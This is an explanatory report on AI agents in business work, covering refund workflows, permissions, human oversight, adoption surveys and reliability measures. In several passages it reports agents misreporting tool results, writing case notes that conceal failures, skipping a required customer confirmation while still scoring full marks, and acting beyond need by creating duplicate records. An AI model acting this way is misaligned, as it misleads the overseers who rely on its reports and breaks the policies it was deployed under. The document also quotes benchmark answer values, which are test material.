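# AI agents in customer service, finance, human resources and content creation: what organisations delegate, what goes wrong, and why they trust without checking

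## What it means to delegate a business task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applicants and write material for publication. Delegating such a task means letting the agent act in the organisation's name. The agent sends the letter or pays the money, and the organisation is responsible for it, often without anyone having looked at it. Whether this is sensible depends a good deal on practical details, such as what the agent is technically able to do and how anyone would discover its mistakes.

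### Agents, chatbots and older automation

Definitions of "agent" vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition and instead lists common features: planning, deciding and acting with some independence over several steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent must interpret a goal, break it into steps, call tools and monitor the intermediate results. This excludes chat interfaces that only answer questions.

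That exclusion is worth keeping because an agent can act on its mistakes. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong returns deadline misleads the customer but doesn't change a record or move money, whereas an agent with the same wrong deadline can pay a refund. The difference is the tool call, a single action that an agent takes through software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model writes the name of a tool and the details to give it, ordinary software runs the request, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes this cycle as observing, proposing an action, validating it and executing it, repeated until the task ends.

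Businesses automated clerical work long before AI agents existed. The most common older method, robotic process automation, uses software bots that imitate a person's clicks and typing according to fixed rules. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places these bots and AI agents on one continuum, according to how much of the task the system decides while running and how much its designers decided beforehand. A rule-based refund bot follows the same steps every time, needs a rule for every case, and breaks when somebody redesigns the screen it clicks on. An agent can work from the written returns policy and the customer's own words, so it can deal with someone who writes that the kettle "sort of works". The drawback is that nobody decided in advance what should happen to that customer.

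*A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for tasks that follow a set order. Most real systems fall between the two. The enterprise deployments behind the *Capability Framework* were mostly workflows with a few agentic steps, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes older automation platforms that now offer blocks for calling an agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer's email or route it to the right employee. So a company that announces an "AI agent for refunds" might have a model that chooses its own steps in each case, or a fixed pipeline in which the model only reads the email and picks a category. Anyone looking for errors needs to know which it is, because the model in the fixed pipeline can pick the wrong category but can't skip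 the identity check.

### One refund, from the message to the case record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change records. *LifeMem* (2026) reproduces a run from it in which a customer wants to return an electric kettle and a wall clock. The account below follows that request as an example of the work, adding the payment and paperwork that a real shop would need.

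When the message arrives, the agent has to establish what the customer wants and who the customer is. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the shop's policy, which requires the agent to find the account by email address, or by name and postcode, even when the customer gives an account number. In the kettle case, the agent's first tool call uses the name and postcode to look up an account identifier. The customer will probably object if the agent mistakes an exchange for a return, but if it opens the wrong person's account, the first sign may be a complaint from that person weeks later.

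Next the agent reads the policy. It needs the current version and the clause that fits the case. IMDA lists reliance on outdated policies among the failures that human overseers should learn to recognise. This failure is hard to notice because an agent that applies an expired returns window still gives a fluent answer, with no error message. An overseer would find the mistake only by comparing the answer with the current policy.

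The agent then looks up the order. The customer wrote "wall clock", but the shop's records hold a ten-digit item number, a price, a delivery status and a payment method. If the agent enters an order number that doesn't exist, it gets an error, but if it enters a valid number for the wrong order, it gets a normal-looking record and continues from there.

The agent then decides whether to grant the request. It has to check that the order has arrived and that the one return or exchange the shop allows per order hasn't been used. Complaints are a poor guide to overpayment because customers who receive money in error mostly have no reason to complain, unlike those whose valid claims the agent refuses. The agent may also escalate the case, meaning pass it to a person, but the shop's policy permits this only when the request falls outside what the agent can do.

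Before changing any record, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. In the printed kettle run, which may be abridged, the agent processes the return right after looking up the order, without this step. The final database would be the same either way, so, as Yao and colleagues concede, an agent can break the policy by skipping the confirmation and still get full marks under their scoring.

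The agent issues the refund with a single tool call, which must contain the right items, amount and payment method. The software catches some errors. In the simulated shop, it returns an error and issues no refund if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. In the same benchmark's airline section, the agent enters how many bags a passenger must pay for, and no code checks the number against the passenger's allowance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that call real tools with incorrect details or misreport what a tool returned. Somebody who compared the payment ledger with the order would see a wrong amount.

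The agent then writes to the customer, and the message has to match what happened. The shop's return tool only changes the order's status to "return requested". If the agent tells the customer "your money is on its way", it has misinformed them, even though the order record is correct.

Last, the agent records the case. Other staff will rely on that note, and the monthly statistics will be based on it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on agents whose reports conceal failures, but an agent that has not detected its own mistake can do the same damage. If it opened the wrong order in the third step, its note will still read "refund issued under policy, customer informed, case closed". This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks complete and triggers no alarm. At least half of the mistakes above are silent errors. Market Realist quotes Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company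 Agiloft, who calls the problem "silent failure at scale".

### Permissions and reversibility

An agent's permissions determine what it can read, change, send or spend, regardless of its instructions. An instruction such as "never refund more than $200 without approval" works only if the language model complies every time, whereas a payment tool that rejects anything above $200 enforces the limit even when the model doesn't comply. IMDA recommends building limits into the tools wherever possible and giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. It also advises that employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

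IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to choose among them. One agent might have wide access to customer accounts but have to follow a rigid procedure, while another might choose its own steps but have only a search tool. The second agent's greater independence does not by itself make it more dangerous.

The harm from a wrong action depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. A shop can ask for its money back, but it must then negotiate with the customer. Xu's survey describes agents that handle read-only queries with little deliberation but require extra checks or human confirmation before payments and other irreversible steps.

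In the refund case, two of the seven steps are irreversible, the payment and the email, and they are the purpose of the task. Anthropic estimated a much lower share, 0.8%, after using Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public interface, and gave an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. But almost half of those calls came from software engineering, and long coding jobs with many small file edits weigh heavily in such a count. Actions can also become irreversible over time. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the parcel leaves, but only if someone notices the error before then.

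### Four ways to keep a person involved

"Human in the loop" means that a person approves, reviews or can stop what the agent does. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had a human in the loop "in some way", which could mean a supervisor reviewing every payment or someone glancing at a log. Four arrangements are common, and each fails in a different way.

- A person approves each action before it happens. For the refund, an employee sees the proposed payment and accepts or rejects it. This is the only arrangement that can stop a wrong payment from leaving, but it works only if the employee looks at the order and the policy as well as the agent's summary, and it uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Approvers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement.
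- A person reviews all finished work. This suits a draft report, which can wait on someone's desk. It suits refunds badly, since by then the customer has the money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone misses errors in any case, because the fault often lies in a step that the output doesn't show.
- A person reviews a sample. The organisation learns roughly how often the agent goes wrong, and leaves the errors outside the sample where they are. Rare faults slip through easily: if one refund in 500 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing no wrong refund at all.
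- A person sees only the exceptions that the agent escalates. This is the cheapest option, and it depends on something recognising the exception. The shop's policy tells the agent to escalate requests outside its scope. The wrong wall clock is well within scope.

Organisations can mix these approaches. IMDA's guidance includes the case of Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses its own agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos is describing its own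 product, but the logic seems right: sampling is tolerable for password resets because a mistake found late does little harm, though it would be less suitable for refunds.

People can also stop an agent midway, which is a realistic option for long tasks. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to stepping in when needed. A refund, however, may be over in seconds, which leaves very little time to intervene.

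### Relying on a system without trusting it

Trust is the belief that an agent will do the task properly, and reliance is acting on its work, with or without that belief. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on cases such as autopilots and ship navigation, treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It held that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, a pilot can trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real performance, and Lee and See call trust that exceeds that performance overtrust.

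People may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar among students, who trusted human teaching assistants more but relied readily on AI because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. Interviews with students are weak evidence about companies, but a support desk with a queue at three in the morning has a similar reason to rely on AI.

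The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something means planning on its happening, which one can do despite having doubts. Suppose a shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 2% of them are wrong, so the shop loses $800 a day. If employees would cost more than that, the shop can sensibly plan on the agent clearing the queue even if nobody thinks it is good at its job, with a cap on each refund to limit losses on a bad day.

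But somebody has to know that the figure is 2%. At 10% the loss is $4,000, and the sum leaves out refunds that the agent wrongly refused. The figure has to come from verification, which means gathering evidence, independent of the agent's own report, that its work is correct. That evidence can come from the payment ledger and the order record, but not from the case note.

Checking on a person can amount to distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that, beyond some point, the more one monitors people, the less one trusts them. It is less clear that this applies to software. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) observes that philosophers broadly agree that people rely on artefacts but disagree about whether people can trust them. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking a chatbot is a routine unconnected with trust. That view seems the better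 one for business agents, since a bookkeeper can reconcile the bank statement every month without distrusting the bank. It is harder to establish how often people check AI output in practice because, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), nearly every study measures reliance but many do not measure verification.

Verification is easy in the simulated shop because the correct outcome is known in advance. *Counsel* (2026) explains that the benchmark does not rely on the agent's claim of success. It compares the final database with a known correct state and checks that the customer received the required information. In one task, the only permitted change is the return of a single water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain two exact sums, 54.04 and 41.64. A real shop has no such answer key, so an employee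 has to work out the right refund case by case. Even specialists make mistakes when writing answer keys. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, reports that the original still contains tasks that no agent could solve and tasks without a single fixed answer.

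## Which business functions use agents and how much freedom they get

Published estimates of the share of organisations that use AI agents range from a few per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Most of this variation comes from differences in who was surveyed and what counted as use. How much freedom organisations give their agents is harder to measure, because a manager may know that the support desk uses an agent but not how many refunds it issues before anyone checks them.

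### Two surveys of the same departments

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which excludes plain chatbots. The report separates organisations that are experimenting with or piloting agents from those that are "scaling" them, which roughly means they have finished their trials and are spreading agents through ordinary work.

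Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications and automating tasks, commissioned a survey of 513 American managers in September 2026. Of these managers, 71% said their organisation had agents in production and another 17% said it was testing them (Steele, 2026, *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*). The two surveys cover similar departments, but their figures are very different.

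| Function | Tinkoff and colleagues: scaling agents, 2026 | Steele: using agents, 2025 | Steele: using agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 9% (service operations) | 49% | 57% |
| Marketing | 8% (together with sales) | 31% | 39% |
| Human resources | 7% | 30% | 43% |
| Finance | 5% (together with strategy) | 24% | 41% |
| IT and engineering | 12% (IT), 10% (software engineering) | 35% | 44% |

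Much of the gap has more ordinary causes than Zapier's interest in selling automation, although the article does end with an invitation to try the product.

The surveys probably differ most in the stage of use they count. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, while 73% said it was at least experimenting with them. The 73% is the fairer comparison with Zapier's 88%, which also includes organisations that are only testing agents. A bank with one agent summarising complaints for a single team would count towards the 73% and the 88%, but not the 40%.

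The samples differ too. Zapier's respondents all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and had all used AI professionally, and the second requirement excludes many people whose workplaces don't use AI. McKinsey's respondents came from organisations of every size, and their use of agents varied widely with company size. At companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, only 22% reported scaling agents, about the same as a year earlier, while the share at larger companies rose from 27% to 40%. Over 40% of respondents at the smaller companies reported no use of agents.

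McKinsey also calculated its figures for each function in a way that makes them look small. It asked about agents in a function only if the respondent's organisation regularly used AI there, but reported the answers as a share of all respondents. If 35 of 100 respondents had AI in human resources and seven of those were scaling agents there, the published figure would be 7%, although a fifth of the organisations using AI in human resources would be scaling agents. The published figure is a reasonable estimate of how common agents are overall, but a poor guide to what a company already using AI in human resources is likely to do.

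Steele's article doesn't define "agent", so a manager could count a chatbot that answers questions about holiday allowances. The surveys are also a few months apart, and Zapier's figure for agents in production rose from 40% in October 2025 to 71% in September 2026. If the rise was steady, about nine points of it came after McKinsey had closed its questionnaire.

The ranking of departments is uncertain. The difference between 9% in service operations and 7% in human resources is about 35 people out of 1,719, in an online survey that did not use a random sample and weighted answers by the size of each country's economy. Finance is near the bottom of McKinsey's list, but in Zapier's survey it had the biggest increase of any department and overtook marketing. This may be partly because McKinsey calls its category "strategy and corporate finance", which suggests budgets and acquisitions. A respondent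 whose company uses an agent to match invoices to purchase orders might not report it there. Neither survey has a category for content creation. Marketing is the closest, but an agent that drafts internal reports might be counted under knowledge management, where 11% of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling.

Both surveys indicate that agents have spread well beyond software teams and that large organisations are ahead. They don't show that agents pay for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI of any kind had affected operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Respondents most often reported that AI had lowered costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, but two of those three functions rank near the bottom for agent use. A good part of the savings therefore probably comes from other kinds of AI.

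### The official American figures

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. In early May, 19.8% had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest figure is 25.0% of US establishments, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months, according to a Goldman Sachs tracker cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A rise of five points in about half a year is quick for an entire economy.

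Older figures from the same survey are lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function.

The Census question covers AI of every kind, so a shop owner who asks a chatbot to polish a job advert would answer yes. Since agents are only one kind of AI, 25% is a rough ceiling on the share of American businesses that use them, although it misses owners who don't realise that software they bought contains one. The gap between that ceiling and Zapier's 88% makes more sense given that many businesses are very small, and small firms use AI less. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Use also differs by sector, at about 34% in finance and insurance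 and 14% in retail.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. When they weighted firms by number of employees, the figure rose to 32%, because big employers use AI more. Their data come from extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey over the winter of 2025–26.

The same questions provide official figures on use by function, though for AI in general rather than agents. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Since 18% of American firms used AI at all, about 9% of all firms (52% of 18%) used it in sales and marketing, including chatbots. More than half of the firms using AI had it in three functions or fewer, and 66% said that it only helped people with their tasks and neither replaced tasks nor created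 new ones.

About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's extra questions, a very large sample for this field, but they were only around 10% of those the Bureau approached, and the firms that didn't answer may differ from those that did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also notes in its abstract that employees sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. A manager may therefore honestly answer no while an employee is pasting invoices into a chatbot.

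Surveys not run by vendors can also report high adoption, though "using AI" can evidently mean very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by economists from central banks and universities, found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

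The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's training programme for small-business owners. Of those surveyed, 86% used AI, mostly through standalone chatbots, and 18% reported using agentic AI. People who sign up for a bank's business course are presumably keener on new tools than most, so the share using agents is likely to be lower among small firms generally.

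### What the logs show

These surveys provide little information about what an agent may do before a person steps in. Anthropic's records are more informative. For its study, the company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026.

Software engineering accounted for by far the most calls in Anthropic's data, while customer service, sales, finance, business intelligence and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Long coding jobs inflate software's share, so these figures can be consistent with surveys in which more than half of large organisations have agents in customer support. If a company had one coding agent and one refund agent, almost all its calls would come from the coding agent.

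About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Not all such safeguards involve a person. The separate estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is probably too high. Anthropic's manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it ruled out human involvement, but sometimes reported it where there was none. A customer's message in the conversation could cause this error. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human supervision that Anthropic could see.

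Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent was acting without explicit human instructions. Some office tasks scored high on autonomy and low on risk, such as sending meeting reminders (7.6 and 1.7) and watching an inbox for urgent business messages (7.5 and 1.7). Retrieving patients' medical records scored higher on risk (4.4) than on autonomy (3.2). This is roughly what one would hope for, with agents given more freedom where mistakes do less harm. However, a group of agents making cryptocurrency trades scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which seems too low. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real, and it warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

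People were less involved in complex tasks. They had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less closely. The first explanation should also apply to office work. An employee can approve a single refund, but can hardly approve each of the several hundred small decisions in a month's bookkeeping.

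The evidence on experience comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. The interruptions suggest that some experienced users are watching, as Anthropic believes. But experienced users also let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and the data don't show whether they had looked and were satisfied or weren't watching.

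There are other reasons to be cautious about the trend. Claude Code asks for approval of every action until the user changes the setting, so part of the increase may be people getting round to changing it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic points out that software work is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The company expects people may be slower to give agents more freedom in fields such as law or finance, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. That is sensible, but it can't be tested with Claude Code's records.

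The agent can also hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. Asking more questions when the work is harder shows that the agent can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments.

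Anthropic saw only its own models' traffic and could not link individual calls into whole cases. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. Organisations may also check actions later, for example when a shop has an accountant review every refund the next morning, and the records would not show this. The figures therefore cover only supervision at the moment of action.

### What the builders say

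For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 questionnaires, keeping the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use.

Their best-known result is that 68% of these systems carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% fewer than five. Ten steps is a tight limit for writing software but quite a loose one for a refund. The kettle refund took about seven steps from the first message to the case note, including the payment, so an agent with a limit of ten could finish the whole job before anyone looked at it. Also, the question was about intervention by the user, who in customer service may be the customer. A customer who replies "yes, the kettle" interrupts the agent but doesn't check its work for the shop.

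What agents may do within those steps is probably a better measure of their freedom, and the interviews are more informative about this than the percentages. In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders had fixed the order of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can use its judgement within each stage but can't skip or reorder the stages. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only inside a sealed test environment with automatic checks on its output.

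Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Some gave the agent read-only access, so it could write a report for an engineer but change nothing. Others gave it the same permissions as the employee it was serving, or had an expert approve each recommended action. Many released agents to their own staff first, where errors do less harm and someone who knows the subject is nearby. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. These practices fit the advice in IMDA's guidance to build limits into the tools. The builders seem to have learned this from hard experience, since they ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top concern far more often than governance.

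Checking is less systematic. About 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's output, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 systems. It covers specialists, operators and end users, whether they judged test answers before release or approved live actions. A little over half used a second language model to grade the output, usually alongside human review. Two of the interviewed teams sent answers that the grading model scored as doubtful to an expert, and also checked a random selection of those it scored as confident. Random checks can catch silent errors, which may well receive a confident score.

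Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. They relied instead on comparing versions in live use, user feedback and monitoring. The reasons were mostly practical. Regulated fields have almost no public test data, and one team spent months collecting and labelling its own. An agent that a supplier adapts to each client also needs a new test for each one. In insurance, the first sign of a wrong decision may be a financial loss or a delayed approval weeks later. Teams in that position can tell whether users seem content but can't measure how often the agent is wrong.

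Pan and colleagues say these percentages are not estimates for all agents. They found respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course and their own professional contacts, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Teams that talk to researchers about their agents are probably proud of them, so ordinary practice may well be less careful. Half of the interviewed teams said they used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. More capable models might have led teams to loosen the limits on their agents, though some had found that a new model could break a system built around the old one.

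Zapier's more recent survey, from September 2026, suggests that agents still need a good deal of help. Only 30% of managers at organisations with agents said that the agents completed more than 60% of their tasks without human intervention. The figure was 77% where most of the agents were part of a larger automated workflow, and 8% elsewhere. Steele takes this as a reason to connect agents to such workflows, which is what Zapier sells. An equally possible explanation is that companies automate simple tasks first, and agents do well on those anyway. The managers also did not report how many of the tasks were completed correctly, so a refund for the wrong wall clock would count as completed without intervention if nobody noticed the mistake.

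## Why agents that usually succeed can still be unreliable

An agent that gets most cases right can still be a poor choice for unsupervised work. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up, so long tasks fail more often than short ones. Organisations also can't tell from an average success rate whether an agent always fails on the same kinds of case or could fail on any of them, and they need to know this to decide what to delegate.

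### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. If nobody corrects its errors, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, its chance of completing the task without a mistake is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is 93% for the kettle refund, which has about seven steps, and about 82% for a twenty-step task. To complete 99% of twenty-step tasks without a mistake, the agent could make only one error in about 2,000 steps.

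Real workflows vary a lot in length. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases, from order to payment. The median case had five recorded events, but about one in a hundred had 24 or more. If an agent handled each event correctly 99% of the time, it would complete a five-event case without error 95% of the time and a 24-event case 79% of the time. The long cases are probably also harder, with problems such as a blocked payment or a missing receipt, so the agent may well be less accurate at each step.

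If the agent corrects half of its errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and success over twenty steps rises to about 90%. But the agent is most likely to detect mistakes that produce an error message, so the errors that remain tend to be those that produce no message.

An agent that checks more can also make more mistakes. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and its predecessor GPT-5.5 on the same 711 business workflows. According to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the newer model checked more overall, but it also kept acting after it had found the information it needed, for example by creating duplicate records. The GPT-5.6 versions scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower than GPT-5.5.

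The assumption of independence is also usually wrong. If the same awkward cases cause trouble at several steps, the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. An agent that is 99% accurate at each of twenty steps can complete anywhere from 80% to 99% of its tasks. It completes 99% if the same 1% of tasks go wrong at every step, and 80% if no task contains more than one error, because the twenty 1% risks then add up. The usual answer of 82%, which comes from multiplying the twenty accuracies, is therefore close to the worst case. Pal and Bhattacharya also treat the multiplied figure as a conservative estimate when correct steps tend to occur together.

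Escalating the hardest steps to a person can help more than improving the agent on every step. In a twenty-step task, an agent might be 99.9% accurate on sixteen steps and 90% accurate on the other four. If errors are independent, it completes the task correctly about 65% of the time. If a person handles the four hard steps, the success rate rises to 98%. This calculation uses Pal and Bhattacharya's formula, which optimistically assumes that the person gets every escalated step right.

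When a company uses one agent to check another, the check catches fewer errors if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Two agents that are each wrong in 5% of cases would both be wrong in only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but in up to 5% if their errors overlap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that multiplying their separate failure rates is not a valid way to estimate how often both will fail.

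### What a single attempt hides

The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is p^k, and its score for a whole test is the average over the tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, or 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two agents can each score 50% when they try every task once, even if one is steady and the other erratic. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic agent has an even chance of solving each task.

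| | One attempt | All eight attempts (pass^8) | At least one of eight (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A company could delegate half of its work to the steady agent if it knew which half the agent gets right. For example, if the agent handles ordinary returns correctly but always fails on gift vouchers, a shop can send voucher cases to an employee. If nobody has identified the pattern, the steady agent produces as many wrong refunds as the erratic one, and asking again won't help a customer with a voucher.

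An erratic agent has no group of cases that can be safely left to it. It might approve one customer's refund and refuse another's in identical circumstances, which is hard to defend to either of them. It is still useful where someone can easily recognise a good result, as when an editor asks for eight headlines and picks one. Repeated attempts don't help with refunds unless an independent check identifies the right answer before the refund is paid.

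Real agents show both patterns. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports a test for Toloka of 18 models on simulated business tasks, including airline operations and a bank's HR desk. The test graded 75,172 runs by comparing the final database with an expert's answer. The plan was to run each task five times. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52% of tasks on all five runs. Apart from three models that solved almost nothing, models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher on a single attempt than on all five. On most tasks, a model passed either every run or none.

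Failures on tasks with mixed results were not entirely random. When a GPT or Claude model failed such a task more than once, all its failing runs made the same mistake in about three-quarters of cases. For example, a guest had booked a rental advertised with three bedrooms but found only two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs, but twice recorded it as a partial refund when the expert's answer was a full refund. A majority vote across the runs would have given the right answer there, but it would fail on any task where the wrong answer is more common.

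The distinction also matters when a supplier offers a newer model. In de la Gueronniere's comparisons, upgrades turned between 16% and 49% of the mixed tasks into reliable successes, but only 1% to 7% of those that the old model had failed every time. After every upgrade, the new model also failed a few tasks that the old one had always passed. An organisation that has worked out what its agent can do would have to do so again after each change of model.

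Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. The answer key may also be unreliable. If models from competing companies keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the policy may be ambiguous or the expert mistaken. De la Gueronniere does not rule out ambiguity, though he notes that at least one run solved 97% of the tasks.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

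Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. To measure it for outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half the runs. An agent that approves a valid refund in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that approves it in three scores 0.04. The steady agent above would score 1 despite failing half its tasks, because the measure is designed not to depend on how often the agent is right. Two further components, with equal weight, cover whether the agent takes similar actions each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

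Robustness means coping with changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers score it by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% after someone rephrases them, its score for rephrasing is 0.9. They also simulate faults, such as a tool that times out, and change the format of the data, for instance by writing dates differently.

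Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100%, and compare the answer with the result. The main score, based on the standard Brier score, is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence in a wrong answer loses 0.81 on that task.

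An agent's confidence can be misleading in two ways. It may be too high on average, or it may be right on average but no lower for the cases the agent got wrong. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence in every refund and 70% of them are correct. Its calibration is perfect and its main score is a respectable 0.79, but a shop couldn't use its confidence to decide which refunds to send to an employee.

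Safety, in this narrow sense, means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations, with low, medium and high severity weighted at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with a high score can still commit many violations. If 4% of refunds broke a rule with an average severity of 0.5, the agent would score 0.98, yet a shop making 1,000 refunds a day would have 40 violations daily.

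Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out of the average because good scores on the other three could hide a rare disaster.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test; the other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times.

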